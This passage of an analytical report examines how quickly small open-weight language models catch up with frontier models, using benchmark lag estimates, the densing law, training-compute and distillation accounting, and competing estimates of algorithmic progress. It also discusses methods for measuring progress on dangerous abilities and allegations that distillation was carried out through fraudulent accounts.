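That lag depends on the class's size limit. EXAONE 4.0 32B qualifies only under Epoch's newer limit of 40 billion parameters. Under the older limit of 28 billion, the best GPQA score was 68.9%, from Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. By August 2025 this smaller class had still not caught up with o1, a lag of eight months so far.

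Epoch fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small open models and another to those of the best models overall, then measured the average horizontal distance between the two lines instead of relying on single pairs. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Epoch's headline figure of 6 to 12 months comes from these results.

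The three shorter lags are not independent evidence, because the Intelligence Index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Overall, small models were about seven months behind on exam-style tests and about a year behind in users' votes. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that explanation, although the votes have their own biases.

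The LM Arena lag was also shrinking, so the average of 12.4 months is a poor estimate of the lag at the end of the period. Small models gained about 125 points a year and the best models overall about 80, which cut the lag by almost seven months every year. Some of the small models' gain probably came from raising the size limit partway through the series.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* repeated the finding at the end of that year. Epoch does not appear to have updated it since, so the usual figure for consumer hardware is now more than a year old.

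### The lag of open models of any size

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, regardless of size, lagged the best models overall by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates.

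The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient toward the open model. When Epoch instead required a higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

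An earlier Epoch study found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The increase to four months could easily be noise. Epoch says the true gap may be wider because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

In the same data, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. That is between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142.0 and came out a year earlier, and OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.3 and came out ten months earlier. By this rough comparison, a model that fits on a 32 GB machine was about ten to twelve months behind the frontier.

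This result comes from only one model and has a wide margin of error, and another model of similar size may have been better. Still, it suggests that the top of Epoch's old range was a reasonable estimate for small models in early 2026.

### Why one test can't cover several years

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring the whole history of language models with one set of benchmarks. Benchmarks are designed to separate the models of their day, and they stop doing so once every strong model scores near the top, as on the WMDP questions. A trend line based on one set therefore has a misleading flat stretch at each end.

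To solve this, they divided the history into three eras and used different tests for each. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed leader. In the current era of agents, which they date from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, open models took 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

The evidence for a regular halving is weak because it rests on only three data points, one per era. The result also depends on which model counts as the leader. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues used, and open models took six months to pass it, which is closer to two thirds of 8.5 months than to half. Cloutier and colleagues chose the tests partly by personal taste. They caution against trusting them too far, because they still preferred Anthropic's Fable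 5 for their own work even though Kimi K3 had a higher combined score.

Small models reach the top of a test later than large ones, so a test that can no longer distinguish between the largest models may still work well for the 8 GB class. Once a class's models score near the top of a test, researchers should run the old and new tests on several of the same models before switching. Otherwise they can't tell whether a change in the curve comes from the models or the test.

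### Puri's count of over 5,000 models

Puri produced the largest required-size series, using scores from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Each model's score is its average on six tests of instruction following, several kinds of reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The leaderboard did not list the models' creation dates, so Puri used the date each model's configuration file first appeared online. These dates matched the public announcements for the well-known Llama, Mistral and Phi-2 models.

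Puri then set marks at 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. For each mark and date, he recorded the 25th percentile of size among the models that had passed, meaning that a quarter of them were that size or smaller. He fitted an exponential decay to each set of points, a curve in which size falls by the same percentage in every equal period. At the 35% mark, the size fell about tenfold in a year. Repeating the analysis on each of the six tests separately gave similar trends.

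Using the 25th percentile instead of the smallest passing model prevents one tiny model with a lucky or inflated score from moving the curve. But the result depends on which models people upload. Suppose 100 models pass a mark, of which 10 have 7 billion parameters and 90 have 70 billion. The 25th percentile is 70 billion. If hobbyists then upload 40 slightly altered copies of the small models, 50 of the 140 models have 7 billion parameters and the 25th percentile drops to 7 billion. The required size appears to have fallen tenfold, although nobody has built a more capable small model.

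Open-model leaderboards contain many altered copies of popular models, which could have affected Puri's rate. The size of the effect is hard to estimate without repeating the analysis with one entry per original model.

The tenfold fall mostly covers 2024, before small reasoning models became common. Puri's January 2026 paper says it happened "over the past year", but Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the fall can't describe 2025 as a whole. The 35% mark was modest even then, as the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%.

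### The densing law, step by step

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found almost the same rate using a different method. The paper introduced capability density, a single measure of ability per parameter for models of any size, and calculated it by comparison with a family of reference models.

They began by training six small reference models with 5 million to 830 million parameters, using the training data of an existing model called MiniCPM-3-4B. For each one they measured the loss on test questions, meaning how improbable the model finds the correct answer and the reasoning that leads to it. Lower is better. They then fitted this formula:

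loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other four letters are fitted constants. The formula predicts the loss of a reference model of any size.

The next step converts loss into a test score. Most of the six reference models scored little better than guessing, so Xiao and colleagues used larger, well-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 series to fit an S-shaped curve between loss and score. The curve starts near the level of guessing, rises steeply in the middle and flattens near the maximum.

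With both formulas, they could work backwards from any model's score. The score gives a loss, and the loss gives the number of parameters that a reference model would need after training on one trillion tokens. That number is the model's effective size, and its density is:

density = effective size ÷ actual size

The reference models have a density of 1 by definition. MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with about 12 billion parameters. Llama 1, from February 2023, has a density below 0.1, which means a reference model less than a tenth of its size would perform as well.

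Finally, they plotted the density of 29 open models against their release dates and fitted a line through the highest values:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

Here t is the number of days since the release of Llama 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. A straight line in logarithms means exponential growth, with density doubling every ln(2) ÷ A days. The fitted A was 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of 95 days. A shorter calculation gives a similar answer. Gemma 2 9B, released 16 months after Llama 1, also had a density of about 3, so density rose at least thirtyfold. That is almost five doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

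*Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports the result from the version published in November 2025. Across 51 models released up to April 2025, capability density doubled about every 3.5 months.

### Do the two rates agree?

A tenfold yearly fall in required size is nearly the same rate as a density that doubles every 3.5 months. The first halves the required size every 12 × ln(2) ÷ ln(10) = 3.6 months, and the second cuts it by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 3.5), or about 10.8, each year.

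This is good evidence that neither result is a simple calculation error, but weaker evidence for a general law, because the studies overlap so much. Both cover roughly 2023 to early 2025, include the Llama, Mistral and Phi models, and use tests of similar kinds of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. If developers were tuning small models for those tests, both rates would be too high.

The density method also has weaknesses. Its estimate of Gemma 2 9B's effective size, about 27 billion parameters, depends heavily on extrapolating the fitted curve, because it is more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model. If the reference models' loss fell more steeply with size than the fitted curve does, every gain in effective size would be smaller. For models of equal actual size, a 25% larger exponent α would lengthen a doubling time of 3.5 months to about 4.4 months.

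The calculation also becomes unstable near the top of a test, where the S-shaped curve is almost flat and a one-point gain in score can correspond to a very large increase in effective size. A density series that keeps using old tests could therefore show faster growth just because the models' scores are approaching the maximum.

In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing law suspicious. They object to its tiny in-house reference models, missing controls and what they see as statistical tricks that make the result look stronger, but they don't develop these criticisms in detail. They also ask why the law counts parameters and ignores compute, since developers could raise density just by using more compute to train small models. Xiao and colleagues largely agree about the cause, attributing much of the increase to more and better training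 data. The trend matters to anyone tracking what laptop-sized models can do, whatever its cause, but the cause affects how long it can continue.

The law tracks the densest model of any size, and the densest models are often small, so it doesn't show that density rises equally fast at 4 billion and at 100 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was among the best open models of its time but far from the densest. The law also covers only base models, before the later training that turns them into assistants or reasoning models. For models that reason at length, Xiao and colleagues suggest comparing compute per answer instead of parameters. That would be sensible, because most of the small models that people now run at home are reasoning models.

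### From 10 to 47 points on one laptop

The most direct evidence about a single machine comes from Hugging Face's article on the 128 GB MacBook Pro. The article identifies the best open model the laptop could run at each of five dates, based on scores from version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

| Date | Model chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 16 |
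| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The drop to 14 in March 2025 must be a mistake. Qwen2.5 72B was still available, so the best score was at least 16.

The top score in March 2025 among models that fit on this laptop was probably much higher. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B came out on 6 March 2025 and fits easily at 4 bits. In Epoch AI's data, which use an older version of the index, it scored 48, while Qwen2.5 32B scored 26. The article attributes the jump in late 2025 to mixture-of-experts models. But if QwQ-32B was the real leader in March, much of the jump had already happened with an ordinary dense model, and choosing the wrong leader changed both the shape of the curve and the explanation for it.

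The article describes the rise from 10 to 47 as 4.7 times, or a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The rise is real and large, but the ratio is meaningless because an index score is an average of test results, and its zero point depends on how hard the tests are. If Artificial Analysis replaced a fifth of the index with questions that every model answers correctly, the same two models would score 28 and 58, a rise of about two times.

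Expressing the same scores in other ways gives different ratios, and none of the ratios measures how much more intelligent the model is. If the scores are treated as percentages of correct answers, the share of wrong answers fell from 90% to 53%, a 1.7-fold improvement, while the odds of a correct answer rose from 1 to 9 to nearly even, an eightfold improvement.

The article predicts a score of about 75 by May 2027, but that is an arithmetic error. Doubling every 10.7 months would take the score from 47 to 102, and the index can't go above 100. A better summary than a doubling time is that the best score rose by 37 points in two years on version 4.0 of the index, with an explanation of what those points represent. The best summary would list specific tasks that a model on this laptop can do now but couldn't do two years ago.

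Artificial Analysis changed its index twice during those two years, and the article correctly uses scores from a single version. The index has changed again since then, which cut Qwen3.8 27B's score from 52 to 20. Adding the new score to the table above would make it look as if laptop models had become much less capable.

Leaving out the heavily compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash barely changes the curve, because Qwen3.6 27B, a 32 GB model, scored 46 in the same month. On this index, four times as much memory added only about one point in May 2026. This may not hold for other abilities, especially those that depend on storing many facts.

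### Why the best score is usually too high

All these curves follow the top-scoring model in a group, which introduces a bias. A model can score highest because it is the most capable, because it was lucky on the test, or, often, both.

The bias in a class's top score grows with the number of models. Suppose every model in a class is equally capable and each score has a random error of about 3 points. The top score will on average be 1.7 points too high with two models, 4.6 with ten, and 7.5 with a hundred. If the class grew from two models to a hundred, its top score would therefore rise by almost 6 points without any progress. This can't explain a rise from 30% to 62%, but it could explain many of the small gains that developers announce as new records.

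Researchers can correct for luck fairly easily by picking the leading model on one set of questions, testing it again on a fresh set and plotting only the second score. Tuning to the test is harder to correct for, because a model trained on material that resembles the test will do well on every public version of it. Unpublished questions help, and so does checking whether the leader on one test also does well on others. In Epoch AI's table, MiMo 7B matches the distilled Qwen3 8B on GPQA but trails it by 15 points on MMLU-Pro, though some of that difference may arise because the scores come from different sources.

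Missing models can cause the opposite error. Epoch AI left out some potentially important open models because nobody had published suitable scores for them. If the best model in a class is one of the omitted models, the curve is too low and the estimated lag is too long.

### Building the curves for dangerous abilities

None of these studies measured a dangerous ability, and progress on general tests may differ greatly from progress in hacking or virology. For example, GLM's score for writing browser exploits more than doubled in about two months, and no size class's curve on general tests shows a comparable jump in so short a time.

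Code World Model scored 24% on SecureBio's virology test, and the newer Gemma 4 31B scored 43.5%. These scores are the closest thing to a class-score curve for biology, but we can't use them to calculate how fast the class improved, because Code World Model was probably not the best in its class at virology.

Open weights offer an unusually good way to fill this gap because old models remain available, so testers could build a three-year series without waiting three years. They could take the leading models in each memory class for every half-year since 2023 and run them all on today's hazard tests under equal conditions. Using the same version of each test for every model would avoid the problem of changing indexes. Small models are cheap to run, so a written biology test would need little more than some staff time and a few good computers. Hacking tests would cost more because each attempt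 is much longer.

A recent model may have seen public test questions during training, whereas a 2023 model can't have seen questions written in 2025, so the test should include unpublished questions. Modern tools may also get more out of an old model than anyone could when it was new. The results would then show how much the models have improved when used with today's tools, but understate how much a real user's abilities have grown. Testers could measure that difference by rerunning a few old models with the tools of their day.

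## Separating algorithmic efficiency from other causes

A class-score curve shows that newer models of one size scored higher, but not why. Better algorithms are one possible cause. The developer may also have trained the newer model on more text or on a stronger model's answers, taught it to reason at length before answering, or tuned it to the test. Testers may also have given it better tools.

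Except for tuning, all of these give someone with a laptop a more useful model. The cause matters mainly for predicting future progress, because each can stall for a different reason. More training costs the developer money, distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and longer reasoning takes more of the user's time.

### Training compute within one size class

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for training compute is:

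C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters (active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

Meta reports training Llama 3 8B on "over 15 trillion" tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives about 36 trillion for all Qwen3 models, including Qwen3 8B, which has 8.2 billion parameters. The table also includes an older model from the same size class, with figures from Epoch AI.

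| Model | Release | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 4,390 | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

Qwen3 8B took about 2.5 times as much compute to train as Llama 3 8B and 21 times as much as Llama 2 7B. A chart that groups models by size puts all three in the 7-to-9-billion-parameter class and doesn't show this difference.

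This fits the growth in training data per active parameter in open models, which Epoch AI puts at 3.1-fold a year. At a fixed size, compute rises in proportion to data, so a class that followed this trend would also use about three times as much training compute each year. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that the best use of a fixed training budget was roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and recent models in Epoch's data have about 20 times that ratio. Developers go far beyond the Chinchilla ratio for small models because extra training is a one-time cost, while a smaller model is cheaper every time someone runs it.

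The model size needed for a given level of performance can fall because of more training data as well as better algorithms. According to the Qwen3 report, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter base model performs about as well as the 14-billion-parameter one from Qwen2.5, and the 32-billion model about as well as the older 72-billion one. On a required-size curve, size roughly halves in seven months. But Alibaba also doubled the training data, from 18 trillion tokens to 36 trillion. The older 14-billion model took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the newer 8-billion one about 1.8 × 10^24, so the smaller model saved no training compute.

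Some of the improvement was still real. The newer models did better than their larger predecessors in science, mathematics and coding. Extra training tokens also help less and less once a model is far past the Chinchilla ratio, so even matching the larger models at equal compute probably took better data or methods.

The formula has one large omission, the training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. This stage has become more important since reasoning models appeared, but developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Chip hours are a poor substitute for compute figures. Llama 3 70B needed almost nine times as much arithmetic as Llama 3 8B, but Meta reports only about five times as many chip hours, presumably because the smaller model used the chips less efficiently.

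### The teacher's compute

Distillation makes training compute even harder to count, because some of it went into another model. Alibaba distilled Qwen3 8B in two phases, first training it on answers from larger models. The small model then generated its own answers, and Alibaba trained it to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of a teacher, either Qwen3 32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. The Qwen3 report says this gave better results than reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) and took less compute.

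The teacher, Qwen3's flagship, has 22 billion active parameters, so its main training took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding all of that to the 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the student, Qwen3 8B, makes the total 3.7 times as high. But Alibaba distilled six small models and would have built the flagship anyway. Dividing the teacher's compute equally among the six adds only about 45% to Qwen3 8B's total. Neither figure is the correct one, so researchers should report the student's and teacher's compute separately.

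That still leaves out some help from earlier Qwen models, which Alibaba used to write textbooks, exercises and code for the main training data, and to extract and clean up text from documents. In total, this text came to trillions of tokens.

Distillation can save a lot of training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. It points out that efficiency estimates usually count only the student's compute, so they attribute the teacher's contribution to better software.

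Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that the benefit of distillation shrinks as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, scored 71.5% on the GPQA science questions. Qwen2.5 models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. On MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8%, against 97.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Distillation seems to have reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA but a hundredfold or more on MATH, so a saving measured on one test is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

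A student's score also doesn't indicate how large its teacher was. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that larger teachers did not always produce better students, and in a longer training run, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than an 8-billion-parameter one. The experiments used small models at the text-prediction stage, so the result may not hold for reasoning. Measuring distillation's contribution reliably requires training the same model with and without a teacher. Usually only the developer can afford this, so outsiders have to rely on what the developer discloses.

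### Chinese open models and American teachers

Many of the best small open models are Chinese, and the large models they were distilled from may have been trained on the outputs of closed American models. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

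In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy.

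The Chinese embassy in Washington, however, had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing took intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Epoch AI, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that distillation is unlikely to be the full explanation, because learning to reason well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning.

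The amount of text involved is weak evidence of how much distillation contributed. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The larger figure is only 0.3% of what Alibaba used to train each Qwen3 model, so copied answers can't have replaced the main training. But there were enough of them to make a real difference to the later stage, where models learn to reason and use tools. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer make up part, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of compute. Distillation therefore looks like one of several causes of Chinese progress, though possibly a big one. The companies and governments that allege or deny distillation all have an interest in the answer.

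The quality of distilled models is also disputed. A White House memo in April said that they match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

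If American companies managed to block distillation from their models, the largest Chinese models would be affected first. Small models could still be distilled from large open models already released, because nobody can withdraw those weights.

### Longer reasoning with the same weights

The effect of reasoning length is easier to isolate because some models let the user switch reasoning on and off. The Qwen3 report gives results for its flagship model in both modes, using the same weights.

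| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 40.1% | 85.7% |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 37.7% | 80.3% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 62.9% | 71.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 89.2% | 92.7% |

Scores in mathematics and logic more than doubled with reasoning, but general knowledge scores rose by only 3.5 points. Reasoning's share of any improvement over time therefore depends heavily on the test.

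Reasoning also made a large difference to small models' science scores. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3 8B a GPQA score of 39.3% without reasoning, compared with the 34.2% Meta reported for Llama 3 8B a year earlier. The version of Qwen3 8B distilled from DeepSeek R1 reached 61% with reasoning. The testers used different settings, but most of the small models' improvement on GPQA clearly came with longer answers.

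Switching reasoning off is an imperfect control, though. Without reasoning, Qwen3 4B scored 41.7% on GPQA, and an updated version from July 2025 scored 62%. The updated model may have learned to work through the problem in its visible answer, which would move the extra tokens there instead of removing them. Testers should therefore count all the tokens a model writes and not rely on the setting.

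A better method is to test each model at several reasoning lengths. Qwen3 supports this by letting the user set a limit on reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the software stops its reasoning and tells it to answer from what it has so far. Testers can then plot the score against compute per answer. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens uses as much compute as a 32-billion-parameter model that writes 5,000. If the newer model scores higher at the same compute per answer, longer reasoning can't explain the difference.

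Reasoning has had a large effect on the best models too. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Another estimate in its survey of software progress is that reasoning initially raised scores on tests such as GPQA and MATH by about as much as ten times more training compute would have. The training methods behind this are an advance in algorithms, but part of the gain comes from the extra compute used to generate each answer.

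### Better tools and tuning to the test

Tools can also raise a score without changing the weights. AISLE's scanner, for example, stopped gpt-oss-20b from raising false alarms about repaired code. Epoch AI's survey includes a 2023 estimate that a single improvement made after the main training, such as better prompting or tool access, was usually worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute.

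Testers can separate the effect of new tools from that of a new model by running both the old and new models with both the old and new tools. The old model's gain from the new tools measures the tools' contribution, and the difference between the two models with the old tools measures the weights' contribution. If the new model gains far more from the new tools than the old one does, the improvement comes from the combination, and a single percentage can't fairly divide it between tools and weights.

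Tuning to the test is the only cause of higher scores that may give the user no added capability, and unpublished questions are the best check for it. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The trend over time was much the same in both groups, which suggests that the progress is real even if the public scores are inflated.

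Part of that difference may come from how testers run private tests. To keep their questions secret, they often use outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and some of these companies may run the models badly. This is less of a problem for laptop models because testers can run them on their own machines.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Most researchers measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. This can mean two things. Catch-up progress is how quickly later developers reproduce an ability with less compute, and researchers can measure it from released models. Frontier progress is how much further the leading developers could get with the same compute, which is harder to measure because nobody trains a giant model with old methods for comparison. Small open models mostly benefit from catch-up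 progress.

For years, the standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, halving every eight months. The study covered only the text-prediction stage, so it left out distilled reasoning and everything else that developers add later. The estimate was also very uncertain, with a range of 1.5 to 64.

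The highest recent estimate comes from Scher, who studied models from 2023 to 2025 using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. For each level on the index, in steps of five points, Scher identified the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through those models. The median fall in the compute required was 16-fold per year across levels. An average weighted toward levels with better data was 57-fold, usually rounded to 60.

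The individual lines vary widely, from a twofold fall per year to almost 30,000-fold, and some are based on only two models. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which used so much compute for its ability that almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average drops to 44-fold and the median stays at 16-fold. Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

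The more serious objection is that many of the later models are reasoning models, which reach a given score with less training but use more compute per answer. Training compute is then no longer a good measure of the compute an ability requires. Scher replied that one attempt at a dangerous task usually takes little compute, so it matters more whether a model can do the task at all. That is reasonable for a short biology question but less so for a long hacking attempt on a home computer, which might take days. The critic still expected roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year, so the two disagreed more about what to call the fall than about its size.

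Scher checked the result against one pair of models. Qwen3 30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5 72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model is a reasoning model, and Alibaba distilled it from larger ones. If it was distilled from the Qwen3 flagship, counting all of the flagship's training compute cuts the saving from tenfold to about 1.4-fold.

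The rest of the gain may not have come from larger teacher models. The Qwen3 report says its mixture-of-experts base models match Qwen2.5 models with ten times as many active parameters. Since the Qwen3 models were trained on twice as much data, they used about a fifth of the training compute before distillation. Large teacher models exist and others can use them, so it is reasonable to include their contribution when measuring how fast an ability spreads.

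A separate calculation gives a similar rate. C = 6ND can be written as 6 × N² × (D ÷ N). If the required model size falls tenfold a year, as Puri found, N² falls a hundredfold. Data per parameter rises 3.1-fold, so compute falls by 100 ÷ 3.1, or about 32-fold a year. The two inputs come from different groups of models, and this rate also includes the effects of distillation and any tuning to the tests, but it makes Scher's range more plausible. It also shows that training compute and model size fall at very different rates, so a 60-fold saving in training compute doesn't mean that the same ability fits in a model a sixtieth of the size.

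### Falling prices and better data

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of using models instead of training them. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, so a model that reasoned for longer cost more. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

Performance here is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and β₂ measures how fast the price falls for models that perform equally well. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models.

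Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a threefold yearly improvement that they attribute to algorithms. Among all models, the yearly fall in price varied widely with ability, from 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group on GPQA to 31-fold for the highest.

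*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this threefold rate matches the one from Ho and colleagues only by coincidence. One study measured the compute needed to train a model and the other the compute needed to use one. The essay suggests that most of the gain in use comes from distilling better large models into small ones, and that improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, add up to less than a tenfold gain. That last figure is a rough estimate by someone who claims no expertise in training models, but experiments on small models lend it some support.

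In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from different years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Beren had already argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" was a misleading name for all progress that extra compute doesn't explain.

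When Patel and Han changed the data and the recipe together, the gain was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is a third of the product of the two separate gains. They warn that data quality may matter less for larger models, which have more room for low-quality text. Their tests were also fairly easy, and they did not study synthetic data, so the experiment leaves out much of what has improved small models since 2024.

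| Source | Level held fixed | What falls | Years | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | text prediction | training compute | 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Scher | Intelligence Index score | training compute | 2023–2025 | 16- to 57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark score | compute per task | 2024–2025 | about 3-fold |
| Patel and Han | score on easy tests | training compute, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
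| Epoch AI's best guess | general capability | all training compute | recent years | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |

These rates measure different things. The lowest excludes distillation, reasoning and new kinds of data, all of which the highest includes. The higher rates are more relevant to tracking what small open models can do, while the lower ones show that better learning methods alone may account for little of the progress.

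### Do the gains depend on scale?

All of these rates assume that an improvement saves the same share of compute for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the Transformer itself, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

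The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute. Extrapolating the measured lines to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and the better balance between parameters and data after the Chinchilla study. At very small budgets, the total gain was below 100-fold.

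This conflicts with Ho and colleagues, who left out gains that grow with scale because such gains seemed negligible in their data. The experiments are more direct evidence, but they used models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 depends on extrapolating a line across five orders of magnitude.

If the finding holds, part of the apparently steady invention comes from a few old ideas becoming more beneficial as compute budgets grow. The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline used for comparison. In one of the paper's examples, the same series of mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't improve relative to ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays constant at twofold.

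The finding that small models gain little from better algorithms applies to models with a small training budget, not to every model with few parameters. Qwen3 8B fits on a laptop, but training it took over a hundred times the study's 2023 budget, so it should get the full benefit of methods that work best at scale. The finding does suggest that progress in laptop models depends on large developers continuing to spend heavily on training them. A hobbyist with little compute would gain much less from the same methods.

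Slower growth in compute might not slow progress as much as this implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation: researchers found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work better on a fixed budget.

### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | What to keep equal | What to report alongside |
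|---|---|---|
| What can someone do with this machine? | memory and minimum speed | tokens and time per task |
| Did training become more efficient? | training compute, 6ND | teacher models, synthetic data and later training |
| How much compute did this ability take in total? | score on the same test | student's and teacher's compute, listed separately |
| Did the model improve apart from longer reasoning? | compute per answer | scores at several reasoning lengths |
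| Did the weights improve or the tools? | tools, then weights | all four combinations of old and new |
| What does it cost to get a task done? | success rate on the same task | tokens, hardware and price |
| Is the improvement more than tuning to the test? | unpublished questions | the public score |

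## Factual knowledge and the limits of shrinking models

Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the model size needed for factual knowledge can't keep falling tenfold a year. If it could, and the same were true of every other ability, a cheap laptop would eventually match today's largest models at everything. Better training can fit a skill such as long division into fewer parameters because one rule covers endless cases, but no rule gives the founding year of a small town. Even if a model has learned that towns of this kind date from between 1500 and 2025, about 500 years remain possible, and specifying one takes about 9 bits. Storing a million such facts therefore takes about 9 million bits, however good the training is.

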